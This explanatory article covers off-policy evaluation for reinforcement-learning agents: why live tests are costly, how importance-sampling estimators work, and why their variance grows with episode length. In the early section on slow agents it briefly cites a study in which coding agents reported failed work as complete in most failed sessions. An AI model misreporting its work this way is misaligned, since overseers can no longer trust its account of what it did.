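# Off-policy evaluation in place of live testing for slow or costly reinforcement-learning agents

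## Why estimate an agent's performance instead of running it?

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) is a family of statistical methods for predicting how well a decision-making agent would perform, using records of episodes in which a different agent made the decisions. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Running the agent and averaging the results is simpler, and there is little reason to do anything else when runs are cheap and harmless. OPE is useful when runs are expensive or risky. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, mention choosing advertisements for website visitors, suggesting treatments for patients and planning a curriculum for a student, all settings where a bad agent can do harm while it is being tested.

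### Returns and values

An agent acts in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment responds with a reward (a number) and a new state. The policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks: π(a | s) stands for the probability that policy π gives to action a in state s. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. Its return is the sum of its rewards,

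G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come late. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. The value of a policy, V(π), is its expected return, i.e. the average that an endless supply of episodes would settle on. A single state has a value too, namely the expected return from that state onward.

Suppose an agent has to find its way out of a maze. The state is the square where the agent stands, and the four actions are moves north, south, east and west. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other step, and the episode ends when it gets out or after 1,000 steps. With γ = 1, each return is either 1 or 0, so the value is the probability of getting out in time. With γ = 0.99, an exit on the 200th step would earn about 0.135, and the value would depend on both how often the agent gets out and how quickly. Suppose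 also that the agent gets out in 30% of episodes, taking 200 steps on average when it does, and reaches the step limit in the other 70%. Time-outs count as failures here, though it is hard to decide how they should count.

### What a live test costs

On-policy testing means running the target policy, the one whose value we want, for n episodes and averaging the returns. The average is correct in expectation. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is the standard deviation of the returns divided by √n. If each return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the probability of success is p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Robotics researchers still report results this way. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a comparison of ways to encode robot actions, gives each success rate as the mean of binary outcomes, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

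For the maze agent, a standard error of 0.02 requires 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.02² = 525 episodes. The average episode lasts 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 760 steps, so the whole test takes about 399,000 steps. At two seconds a step, that is a little over nine days for a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 34%. Halving the interval's width would take about 37 days.

Failed episodes account for 92% of those steps. The table shows the same calculation for other success rates, still assuming 200 steps per success and 1,000 per failure.

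| Success rate | Episodes for a standard error of 0.02 | Average steps per episode | Total steps | Days at two seconds a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 225 | 920 | 207,000 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 525 | 760 | 399,000 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 625 | 600 | 375,000 | 8.7 |
| 70% | 525 | 440 | 231,000 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 225 | 280 | 63,000 | 1.5 |

Estimating a success rate with a standard error of 0.02 takes 225 episodes whether the agent succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, but the agent that succeeds 10% of the time needs more than three times as many steps. The number of steps is highest for agents that succeed a little more than a third of the time. At lower success rates, the number falls, but only because a standard error of 0.02 is less demanding when the success rate is small. At 10%, it is a fifth of the rate being measured.

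Many real agents behave like the one in the maze. In *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate a computer, the main agent's failures ran on average 2.4 times as long as its successes. A weaker agent hit the 100-step cap in 147 runs, though graders scored 15 of those as correct. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compared set-ups for tool use on one software task, reports a median of 181,806 input tokens (the units of text that a language model reads) for failed runs and 81,510 for completed runs. According to *Aegis* (2025), limits on turns and tokens are standard in agent benchmarks, and hitting them caused 45% of the failures in its retail tasks and 83% in its customer-management tasks.

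Agents that can stop on their own may fail well before their time runs out. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) followed coding agents through long software projects and found that only 12% of failed sessions came within five minutes of the time budget. Passing and failing sessions on the same piece of work lasted about equally long, and in 52% of the failures the agent reported the work as complete. None of the maze agent's four actions lets it give up.

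### Three kinds of slowness

Nine days of testing can have several causes, and the cause affects how much OPE can help.

The agent may be slow to decide, as agents built on large language models (LLMs) usually are, because each action takes a call to an expensive model. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing each new agent live uses up a budget of paid calls and can have irreversible side effects. Testing 13 coding agents on 26 tasks for *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) consumed about 24.4 billion tokens. This kind of slowness is largely a matter of money, because tests can run in parallel. Ten copies of the maze agent, each in its own copy of the maze, would finish in under a day with the same total computation. How much computation OPE saves depends on the method. Reweighting logged episodes requires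 only the probability that the agent would give to each logged action, which a computer can work out for many steps at once. A learned simulator has to call the agent at every simulated step, so it saves none of the agent's computation.

Sometimes the environment is the slow part, especially when it is physical. Robot tests are hard to run in parallel and often need people to record outcomes and reset the scene, so researchers typically compare manipulation policies on only 20 to 30 real trials, as *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes. At a 30% success rate, the standard error with that many trials is 8 to 10 percentage points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that it takes about 100 real rollouts (episodes on the robot) to measure one success rate to within ten points. It also cites a worked example in which, after twenty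 trials per policy and an 18-point gap, there was still a more than one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring policy was the better one.

*Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) shows how much manual work larger numbers of trials take. Its dataset contains 3,118 rollouts of seven robot policies on 12 tasks, and 73% of the rollouts failed. Together with 600 human demonstrations, the recordings last only about 26 hours, but an operator had to reset the scene by hand before every rollout and stop each one. OPE is most useful in this setting because it doesn't require anyone to operate the robot once the log exists.

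Finally, steps may be quick but episodes long. Long episodes make live tests slow, but they also make off-policy estimates less reliable. Mousavi and Li (2020) observe in *Off-Policy Estimation for Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* that the variance of most earlier reweighting estimators often grows exponentially with the number of steps. A maze episode of up to 1,000 decisions is long by the standards of this literature, so the maze agent is among the hardest to evaluate off-policy, even though it most needs an alternative to live testing.

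### The estimation problem and the data it needs

Thomas and Brunskill define the problem as estimating a target policy's value, with as little error as possible, from a log of episodes that one or more behaviour policies generated.

The average of the logged returns measures how well the old policy performed, so it can't be relied on to evaluate a new one. Mousavi and Li illustrate this with the video game Pong. In their toy problem with three states and two actions, the error of the plain average stayed the same no matter how much data they added. An estimator has to correct for the difference between the two policies, for instance with importance weights, which count an episode more heavily if the new policy is more likely than the old one to produce it.

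A good log contains the state, the action and the reward at every step, the probability with which the behaviour policy picked that action, and the reason each episode ended. The probabilities are often missing. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the example of a behaviour policy that mixes machine learning with hand-written business rules. For methods that needed the probabilities, they estimated them by training a model to imitate the logged actions. Logs of LLM agents may come from a mixture of models, prompts and versions, so Liu and colleagues treat the behaviour policy as unknown. Their agents see only part of the state, such as the current web page, so the history of observations and actions has to substitute for the full state.

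People overlook the reason an episode ended more often than they should. In the robot data of Selvaraj and colleagues, the last frame of every episode is marked "done". This means that the robot completed the task if the episode was a success, but only that the operator decided to stop if it was a failure. Selvaraj and colleagues warn users of the data about this difference.

Even a complete log supports an estimate only under certain conditions, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states in terms of causal inference. These include consistency, meaning that an action has the same consequences whichever policy picks it, and exchangeability, meaning that the logged choices did not depend on any relevant information missing from the log. Suppose the logged maze runs were steered by a person who could see which doors were open, but the log doesn't record the doors.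 Going east will then look better than it is for an agent that cannot see them.

The remaining condition, positivity, is the one that causes most of the trouble in practice. It is the formal version of coverage, the extent to which the log contains the states and actions that the target policy would produce. Writing b for the behaviour policy, it requires that

if π(a | s) > 0, then b(a | s) > 0

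in every state that the target policy can reach. This typically rules out a deterministic behaviour policy. If the logged agent always turned west at some fork, the log holds no information about turning east there, and a million more episodes would add none.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) distinguishes weak overlap, where the behaviour policy covers one particular target policy, from strong overlap, where it gives every action some chance and the same log can serve any target. Random-policy data formally meets the strong condition, since each of the four moves has probability 1/4, but a random walker may never reach the far corridors within 1,000 steps.

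The error caused by a gap in coverage depends on which actions are missing from the log. Douglas and colleagues give an example with a single decision between two actions, one of which is rewarded 90% of the time and the other 10%. A target policy that picks the better action nine times in ten has a value of 0.82. A reweighted estimate centres on 0.81 if the log lacks the poorer action, but on 0.01 if it lacks the better one.

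### How to measure the error

An estimator turns a log into a number, and a different log would have given a different number. Bias is the gap between the average of those numbers and the true value. Variance measures how widely they scatter around their own average. Mean squared error combines the two:

MSE = E[(V̂ − V)²] = variance + bias²

where V̂ is the estimate and V the true value. The nine-day maze test has no bias and a variance of 0.02², so its mean squared error is 0.0004. An off-policy estimate with a bias of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.01 would do slightly better, at 0.000325. The catch is that an ordinary error bar reflects only the scatter. The bias does not show, and more data need not shrink it.

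Even when the target policy can be run, data from a well-chosen different policy can give a more accurate estimate of its performance. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) showed that such estimates can be unbiased and have lower mean squared error. For single decisions with success-or-failure rewards, Douglas and colleagues derive the best data-collecting policy for a standard reweighting estimator. It picks each action in proportion to π(a | s) times the square root of the action's success probability. If the target policy in their example took the better action only 10% of the time, the best data-collecting policy would take it 25% of the time. This calculation requires knowing the success probabilities. Without them, running the target policy is the safest choice in the worst case, and for a deterministic target it is the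 best choice whether or not they are known. Accuracy is therefore a reason to use OPE only in narrow circumstances, and the main reasons are cost and risk.

How much error is tolerable depends on the purpose. Somebody may want the value itself, to decide whether an agent is good enough to release. Others want to rank several policies, or only to pick the best. Fu and colleagues score the three aims separately:

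- Absolute error is |V − V̂|, the distance between the true value and the estimate.
- Rank correlation (Spearman's) compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true values. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal.
- Regret@k takes the k policies with the highest estimates and subtracts the true value of the best among them from the true value of the best policy overall.

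If four maze policies have true success rates of 0.30, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42, an estimator that returns 0.50, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.62 is too high by 0.20 every time, but its rank correlation is 1 and its regret@1 is zero. A second estimator returns 0.34, 0.36, 0.40 and 0.39. Its average error is under 0.03, but it swaps the top two policies, which lowers its rank correlation to 0.8 and raises its regret@1 to 0.04. Its regret@2 is zero, so a short live test of the two policies it ranks highest could still find the best one.

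Running all four policies live for 525 episodes each would take about 35 days in total, and neighbouring policies would still be less than one and a half standard errors apart. A single log can be used to evaluate all four, provided it covers them all, and evaluating each further candidate takes more computation but no new episodes.

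## How are logged episodes reweighted, and why does the error grow with their length?

Importance weights come from importance sampling, a statistical technique for estimating an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) describes and compares the main forms for reinforcement learning. The method needs no model of the environment, and its basic form is unbiased given coverage. However, the variance of its estimates can grow so fast with episode length that no realistic log is large enough for a reliable estimate.

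### The importance weight

Under a policy π, the probability of an episode τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) is

P_π(τ) = P(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The P factors belong to the environment. They give the chance of each starting state and of each new state after an action, and usually nobody knows them. But the behaviour policy b faced the same environment, so P_b(τ) contains the same factors, and they cancel when we divide one probability by the other:

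w = P_π(τ) / P_b(τ) = ρ₀ · ρ₁ · ρ₂ · …, where ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

The importance weight w is thus a product of action-probability ratios, one for each decision. Suppose the behaviour policy chose between two actions, A and B, with equal probability, and the target policy picks A with probability 0.9. Each A in the log multiplies the weight by 1.8, and each B multiplies it by 0.2. The episode A, A, A gets a weight of 5.83, and A, A, B gets 0.648.

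The ordinary importance sampling estimate is the average weighted return of the n logged episodes:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ

To see that it is unbiased, take the expectation over the episodes that b generates:

E_b[wG] = Σ_τ P_b(τ) · [P_π(τ) / P_b(τ)] · G(τ) = Σ_τ P_π(τ) · G(τ) = V(π)

The first sum runs only over episodes that b can produce. Coverage guarantees that these include every episode that π can produce, so the second sum is complete. In the earlier example from Douglas and colleagues, the estimate centred on 0.01 instead of 0.82 because the sum omitted the term for the better action. Setting every return to 1 in the same calculation shows that the average weight is 1.

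The proof doesn't require the recorded state to capture everything relevant. Importance sampling therefore works for agents that see only part of their surroundings, as Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. The proof does require the target policy to be independent of the log. Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the estimate is no longer unbiased if the target policy was computed from the same episodes, so anyone who trains a policy on a log should set part of it aside for evaluation.

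### How fast the weights spread out

The average weight stays at 1, but individual weights scatter more and more widely around it as episodes lengthen. The variance of w is E[w²] − 1, so the expected squared weight is the number to watch. For a single step of the A-or-B example it is

E_b[ρ²] = 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64

If both policies keep the same probabilities at every step, the ratios are independent, so the expected squared weight is the product of the expected squared ratios. With an expected squared ratio of 1.64 per step, it is 1.64¹⁰, or about 141, after 10 steps and 5.5 × 10¹⁰ after 50. The table gives the expected squared weight for several target policies, always with a behaviour policy that picks A and B equally often.

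| Target's probability of A | One step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.64 | 21,000 |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.48 | 7.1 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.7 | 1.16 | 4.4 | 1,670 | 2.9 × 10⁶⁴ |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 141 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 7.0 × 10²¹⁴ |
| 1 | 2 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

When the target policy's action probabilities differ from the behaviour policy's by only five percentage points, the variance of the importance weight still reaches 21,000 after 1,000 steps, the length of a timed-out maze episode.

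Suppose every episode has a return of 1. A single live episode would then give the value exactly, but the ordinary importance sampling estimate from n logged episodes has a variance of (E[w²] − 1)/n. Reducing its standard error to 0.02, the precision of the nine-day maze test, would take about 349,000 logged episodes of 10 steps if the target picks A with probability 0.9, or about 52 million episodes of 1,000 steps if that probability is 0.55.

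Most of this variance comes from episodes that the log almost never contains. After 50 steps, a typical logged episode has 25 As and 25 Bs, and its weight under the 0.9 target is about 8 × 10⁻¹². The target policy would produce 45 As on average, and an episode with 45 As has a weight of about 98 million. The behaviour policy produces 45 or more As in about two of every billion episodes. A log of 10,000 episodes will therefore almost certainly give an estimate and an error bar that are both close to 0, even though the true value is 1.

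Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020) prove a general version of this in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*. Under mild conditions, the weighted return of a logged episode tends to zero exponentially fast with probability one as the episode gets longer, at a rate that depends on how far apart the two policies are. The estimator stays unbiased because a tiny number of episodes have enormous weights.

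The effective sample size expresses the spread of the weights as a number of episodes:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single episode has all the weight. Because the average weight is 1, n_eff in a large log is roughly n / E[w²], where E[w²] is given in the table. For episodes of 10 steps, 10,000 logged episodes are equivalent to about 71 equally weighted ones with the 0.9 target and about 9,050 with the 0.55 target. At 50 steps, the same number of episodes is equivalent to only about 6 with the 0.7 target, and the 0.9 target would need 55 billion logged episodes for each effective one. However, the formula can't return less than 1 for a real log, so its result will be too high when the episodes with the largest weights are missing.

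### Weighting each reward separately

A reward cannot depend on decisions that come after it. Precup, Sutton and Singh therefore proposed a per-decision estimator, which multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that point:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗwₜRₜ, where wₜ = ρ₀ρ₁…ρₜ

The weights and rewards are those of episode i. The estimate is also unbiased. Whatever has happened up to step t, the product of the later ratios has an expected value of 1, so leaving it out doesn't change the expectation of any term.

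Suppose the A-or-B task gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the target policy picks A with probability 0.9. For 10-step episodes, the variance per episode is 13,975 for the ordinary estimate and 1,326 for the per-decision estimate. For 50-step episodes, the per-decision variance is nearly 240 times smaller than the ordinary variance, but more than 400 million times its value for 10-step episodes.

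Per-decision weighting changes nothing for the maze agent. The only reward comes with the final move, so that reward's weight includes every ratio in the episode.

Per-decision weighting increases the variance in some tasks. If a two-step episode always gives rewards of +1 and then −1, the return is always 0, so the ordinary estimate is always exactly right. The per-decision estimate multiplies the two rewards by different weights, so they no longer cancel, and with the 0.9 target its variance is about 1.05. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill calculated exact variances for three small two-step problems. Per-decision weighting raised the variance from 0.12 to 0.2448 in one and from 0.2304 to 0.2688 in another, and lowered it from 0.5424 to 0.4528 in the third.

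Liu, Bacon and Brunskill also give a condition under which per-decision weighting cannot increase the variance. For every reward and every step from that reward onward, the weight up to that step must be positively correlated with the same weight multiplied by the reward. Roughly, the target policy has to favour episodes with high rewards, as they expect near-optimal policies to do.

Even when the target policy is nearly optimal, the per-decision estimator can have a larger error than the ordinary one. In *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, Bossens and Thomas (2022) tested such a policy on a task where the agent walks along a line, loses 1 per step and collects a final reward at the end. On the longest line, the per-decision estimator had a mean squared error of 15.2, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary estimator. This is probably because the losses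 along the good route almost cancel the final reward, as in the two-step example.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalised, divides by the total weight instead of by the number of episodes:

V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The result is a weighted average of the logged returns, so it always falls within their range. An estimated success rate stays between 0 and 1, and if every return is 1, the estimate is 1 however uneven the weights are.

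In exchange, the estimate is biased. If the log holds only one episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's return, which reflects the behaviour policy. Thomas and Brunskill describe how the expected value of a related self-normalised estimator moves from the behaviour policy's value towards the target policy's as episodes accumulate. The bias approaches zero as the amount of data grows without limit.

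If returns are unrelated to weights, the standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the returns divided by √n_eff, where n_eff is the effective sample size. To match the precision of the live maze test, a log would need an effective sample size of 525. That requires about 74,000 logged episodes for the 0.9 target at 10 steps, and about 11 million for the 0.55 target at 1,000 steps.

Precup and colleagues compared the estimators on 100 randomly generated tasks with 100 states and two actions each. The target policy took the first action 80% of the time. One behaviour policy took it 50% of the time, giving an expected squared ratio of 1.36 per step, and the other took it 20% of the time, giving 3.25. In logs of up to 1,000 episodes, ordinary importance sampling was slow and erratic, and the self-normalised version did much better. The per-decision estimator was fairly efficient in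 the long run with the 50% behaviour policy, but slow with the 20% one.

To their surprise, a self-normalised per-decision estimator did rather badly. The formula they give for it may be to blame, since it divides by the sum of the weights over all steps as well as all episodes. If every reward is 1 and the two policies are identical, it returns 1 for episodes of any length, when the true value is the number of steps. Later versions normalise at each step separately:

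V̂ = Σₜ γᵗ (Σᵢ wₜRₜ / Σᵢ wₜ)

According to Jiang and Li, researchers regard this as the most practical estimator in the family when they want a single best guess.

### How much of the growth is unavoidable

Guo, Thomas and Brunskill prove that neither per-decision weighting nor self-normalisation removes the exponential growth in general. In their example, an agent starts in the first of two parallel corridors, where one action moves it a step forward and the other moves it permanently to the second corridor. The only reward is 1, for taking the forward action H times in a row. The behaviour policy picks between the actions at random, and the target policy always goes forward, so its value is 1.

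A logged episode earns the reward with probability 1/2ᴴ, and each episode that does has a weight of 2ᴴ, so the variance of the per-decision estimate is (2ᴴ − 1)/n. The self-normalised estimate is exactly right once the log contains a successful episode, but until then Guo and colleagues set it to 0. If H is 10, a log of 1,024 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no success. If H is 50, it takes about 10¹⁵ episodes to bring that chance down to 37%.

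This is a worst case built for the proof, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that exponential growth is also normal for ordinary importance sampling. If the two policies differ, the ratios are bounded and the environment doesn't get stuck in one region, the variance grows at least exponentially with the number of steps once episodes are long enough.

Per-decision weighting can avoid this if discounting shrinks the rewards faster than the weights grow. If γ times the largest possible ratio is at most 1, for example, the variance grows no faster than the square of the episode's length. But this condition is very restrictive for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, no ratio may exceed about 1.01, so in the A-or-B example the target policy could pick A at most 50.5% of the time.

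A cleverer estimator might be expected to do better, but Jiang and Li show that there is a limit. Their lower bound applies to every unbiased estimator, in tasks where the reward comes at the end and no two histories lead to the same state. The variance per episode is at least

Σₜ E_b[wₜ₋₁² · Var(V(sₜ))]

where Var(V(sₜ)) is the variance in the target policy's value that comes from the environment's random choice of the next state, given everything before it. The last term covers the randomness of the final outcome. Each piece of randomness thus counts in proportion to the squared weight that has built up by the time it occurs.

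If the environment is deterministic, the bound is zero. Suppose instead that every 10-step episode ends in success with probability 0.3, whatever the agent does. All the randomness then comes at the end, and for the 0.9 target the bound is 141 × 0.21, or about 30 per episode. A standard error of 0.02 again requires about 74,000 episodes, so no unbiased method could improve on the rough figure for weighted importance sampling.

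The bound does not cover biased estimators, and it is largest where every history is unique. In the maze, by contrast, many routes lead to the same square. For such tasks, Jiang and Li derive a smaller bound in which a visitation ratio (how often the target policy reaches a state and action, relative to the behaviour policy) replaces the product of all the earlier ratios.

### Clipping weights and shortening the product

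Clipping lowers every weight above a chosen ceiling to that ceiling, which adds some bias but can greatly reduce the variance. With the 0.9 target, 10-step episodes and a return of 1 every time, a ceiling of 10 affects only episodes with nine or ten As, which make up 11 in every 1,024 logged episodes. The variance per episode drops from 140 to 1.8. But the target policy would produce such episodes 74% of the time, and the estimate now centres on 0.37 instead of 1. Clipping gives the lower mean squared error in logs of up to about 350 episodes, but does worse in larger logs because the bias remains.

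Another option is to cut the episodes short, but Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) warn in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* that this often causes a bias that is hard to control. The maze agent takes 200 steps on average when it succeeds, so analyzing only the first 50 steps would miss every later escape.

Jiang and Li changed the task instead. One of their tests was mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to reach the edge of a valley. Episodes typically last about 400 steps, which they considered potentially too long for importance sampling. They therefore made each action last four steps and capped episodes at 100 decisions. They still had to crop some estimates that fell outside the range of possible values.

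The product of ratios gets shorter, without added bias, if the policies choose between routines that last several steps. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill study agents that pick from a fixed set of such routines, known as options. If both policies use the same routines and differ only in how often they pick each one, the steps inside a routine need no ratios. A 1,000-step episode made up of 50-step routines would then involve only 20 ratios. For an episode of H steps, with routines of at least J steps, the worst-case variance grows as 2^(H/J) instead of 2^H. In a simulated taxi task with unreliable sensors, three-step routines cut the mean squared error by roughly a factor of ten.

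For ordinary policies, the analyst can leave out the ratios of decisions that hardly affect the reward. Split the weight on a reward R into two parts, W₁ and W₂. Since the average of W₁ is 1,

E[W₁W₂R] = E[W₂R] + Cov(W₁, W₂R)

Dropping W₁ therefore causes a bias as large as the covariance, which is zero if the decisions behind W₁ do not affect the rest. Guo and colleagues used this to build an algorithm called INCRIS. For each reward, it keeps only the k most recent ratios, choosing k to minimise the estimated squared covariance plus the estimated variance. They tested it on episodes of 50 nearly independent rounds, to simulate treating a diabetic patient day after day. Its mean squared error was about a tenth that of the other importance sampling estimators. However, INCRIS estimates the covariance from noisy weights, and Bossens and Thomas caution that this estimate can be very inaccurate.

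Bossens and Thomas propose dropping ratios by state instead of by time. They fit a model to the log and drop the ratios in any state where the model predicts almost the same future return for every action. Their upper bound on the variance then grows exponentially only with the number of visits to the remaining states. In the line-walking task, the agent's choice matters only at the start and next to the two ends. With 1,000 episodes in the log, dropping the other ratios reduced the ordinary estimator's error on the longest line from 0.30 to 0.003.

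The gains were smaller elsewhere. In a stock-management task with 1,000 episodes, the normalised error of weighted importance sampling fell from 0.082 to 0.012. In a taxi task with an effective length of 1,000 steps, it fell only from 8,234 to 7,949, and at 250 steps it rose from 441 to 473.

This approach can go wrong in the maze. A single step in the wrong direction wastes about two steps out of 1,000, so almost every square might pass the test on its own. But if the analyst dropped the ratios for all of them, the estimate would be the average logged return, which measures the behaviour policy. Bossens and Thomas's limit on the bias therefore depends on the number of ratios dropped, the threshold and the accuracy of the model.

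### When the behaviour probabilities are unknown

Every ratio has b(aₜ | sₜ) in its denominator. When a log lacks these probabilities, analysts have to estimate them with a model fitted to the logged actions, as Fu and colleagues did.

Small errors in the model of the behaviour policy compound with each step. Suppose the behaviour policy picks A with probability 0.5, but the model's estimate is 0.52 in every state. If the target policy picks A with probability 0.9, the average weight, which should be 1, is 0.97 after one step and 0.21 after 50. If the model's estimate is 0.48 instead, the average weight after 50 steps is 5.2. When all returns are equal, the ordinary estimate is wrong by the same factor. Self-normalisation helps a lot. With the 0.52 model and a large log, the self-normalised estimate is the value of a policy that picks A 89.3% of the time instead of 90%.

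Estimated logging probabilities can work better than the true ones. Consider 100 episodes of a single decision, in which A came up 52 times and B 48 times by chance. With the true probability of 0.5 for each, the A episodes have a combined weight of 93.6 and the B episodes 9.6. With the observed frequencies of 0.52 and 0.48, the combined weights are exactly 90 and 10, which match the target policy's proportions because the estimated probabilities correct for the chance imbalance in the sample.

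Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) analyse a stronger version of this effect in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*. Earlier experiments had found that letting the fitted probabilities depend on the episode's history can help, even when the real behaviour policy depended only on the current state. Zhou and colleagues prove that using the history lowers variance in large samples, and more so with longer histories, but increases bias in small samples.

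The A-or-B example shows why, if we assume the environment is deterministic. When the fitted probabilities depend on the whole history, the average weight equals the probability that the target policy produces one of the action sequences in the log. For 10-step episodes, a log of 10,000 contains nearly all of the 1,024 possible sequences, so the average weight is almost exactly 1 and hardly varies from one log to the next. For 50-step episodes, a log of the same size contains almost none of the possible sequences, and the average weight is about 10⁻¹¹.

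## What can data from a random policy reveal?

The easiest way to know the logged action probabilities is to set them in advance. If a computer picks each of the maze agent's four moves with probability 1/4, the denominator of every ratio is 1/4, and nobody has to model the behaviour policy. The choices can't depend on anything missing from the log, such as which doors were open. Every action also has a nonzero probability in every state the log covers, so the same log can be used to evaluate any number of target policies, including ones designed later.

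Random data can also be quick to collect. If each maze step takes two seconds because an LLM has to decide on a move, a random policy saves nearly all of that time. But if the environment itself takes those two seconds, 10,000 random episodes would take about 231 days, because a random walker almost always reaches the limit of 1,000 steps. Random actions can also do harm. Douglas and colleagues point out that random recommendations could make a service much worse for its users during the logging period.

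### One decision at a time

Random logs work best for one-step decisions, in which an action affects only its own reward. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues note in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits* that this makes such problems simpler than full reinforcement learning. On a news site, for example, the story one visitor sees doesn't determine who visits next, so a random log contains the same mix of visitors any other policy would face.

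*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used a log of randomly chosen stories to compare ways of choosing the lead story on Yahoo's front page. The method, known as replay, goes through the log one visit at a time. It counts a visit, and whether the visitor clicked, only if the new policy would have shown the same story as the random policy. In a replay of more than 33 million events, a personalised algorithm earned 12.5% more clicks than one that treated all visitors alike.

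With K stories to choose from, replay keeps each visit with probability 1/K, regardless of who the visitor is or which story the new policy picks. The kept visits are therefore a fair sample of all visits, and their click rate is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's live click rate. Collecting T matches takes KT logged visits on average. For a deterministic policy, replay is the same as self-normalised importance sampling, since every match has weight K and every other visit has weight 0.

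In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) checked replay against live traffic. Their random log held about 40 million events from ten days, with about 20 stories available at any moment, so a policy's choice would match the logged story in roughly two million events. If 4% of visitors clicked, the standard error of the estimated click rate would be 0.014 percentage points. Meanwhile, another group of visitors saw whichever story had the highest estimated click rate. The replay estimates were very close to the live click rates, both for individual stories and for the policy's overall rate each day.

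For this comparison, Li and colleagues counted repeated views of a story by the same live visitor as a single visit. Visitors often saw the same winning story several times, and people are probably less likely to click on a story they have already seen. Business rules missing from the log also changed the live click rates, but by a similar factor for each algorithm, so the algorithms' relative performance in replay carried over to live traffic.

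Replay discards 95% of the log when there are 20 stories. Dudík and colleagues point out that it can discard even more if the log isn't uniform. To stay unbiased, it then has to discard most matches on common actions so that they don't outnumber matches on rare ones. If the target policy sometimes picks a story that the logging policy showed 1% of the time, replay keeps only about 1% of the log.

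### When every move has to match

In each episode, the maze agent makes many decisions, and each affects where it makes the next. If the agent is deterministic, a logged episode has a weight above zero only if every move matches the one the agent would have made. The table shows the average number of random episodes needed to get one match.

| Actions to choose from | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 200 steps |
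|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 4 | 4 | 1,024 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ |
| 20 | 20 | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶⁰ |

Yahoo's problem is in the bottom left corner. The maze agent has four moves, so a random policy needs about 1.1 × 10¹² episodes to match it for 20 steps, and each further step multiplies that number by four. A log of a million random episodes would contain about one that matches the agent's first ten moves.

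Some randomness in the target policy helps, but not enough. If the agent picks its favourite move 85% of the time and each of the other three 5%, the expected squared ratio is 2.92 per step. With 20-step episodes, it would still take about two billion random episodes to provide as much information as one equally weighted episode.

If the exit is 200 steps away, the estimate from a random policy's log and its error bar will almost certainly both be 0, however good the agent is, much as in the earlier 50-step example.

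### Covering actions but not states

If the recorded state captures everything relevant, the log doesn't have to contain whole episodes that match the target policy, because an analyst can piece together the policy's route from parts of different episodes. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) proves when this works for environments with a finite number of states. In a deterministic environment, a log is enough to evaluate a policy exactly, whatever the rewards, if and only if it contains at least one example of every combination of state and action that the policy would produce. In a random environment, the log must also reproduce the probabilities of what happens next, which may take an infinite amount of data.

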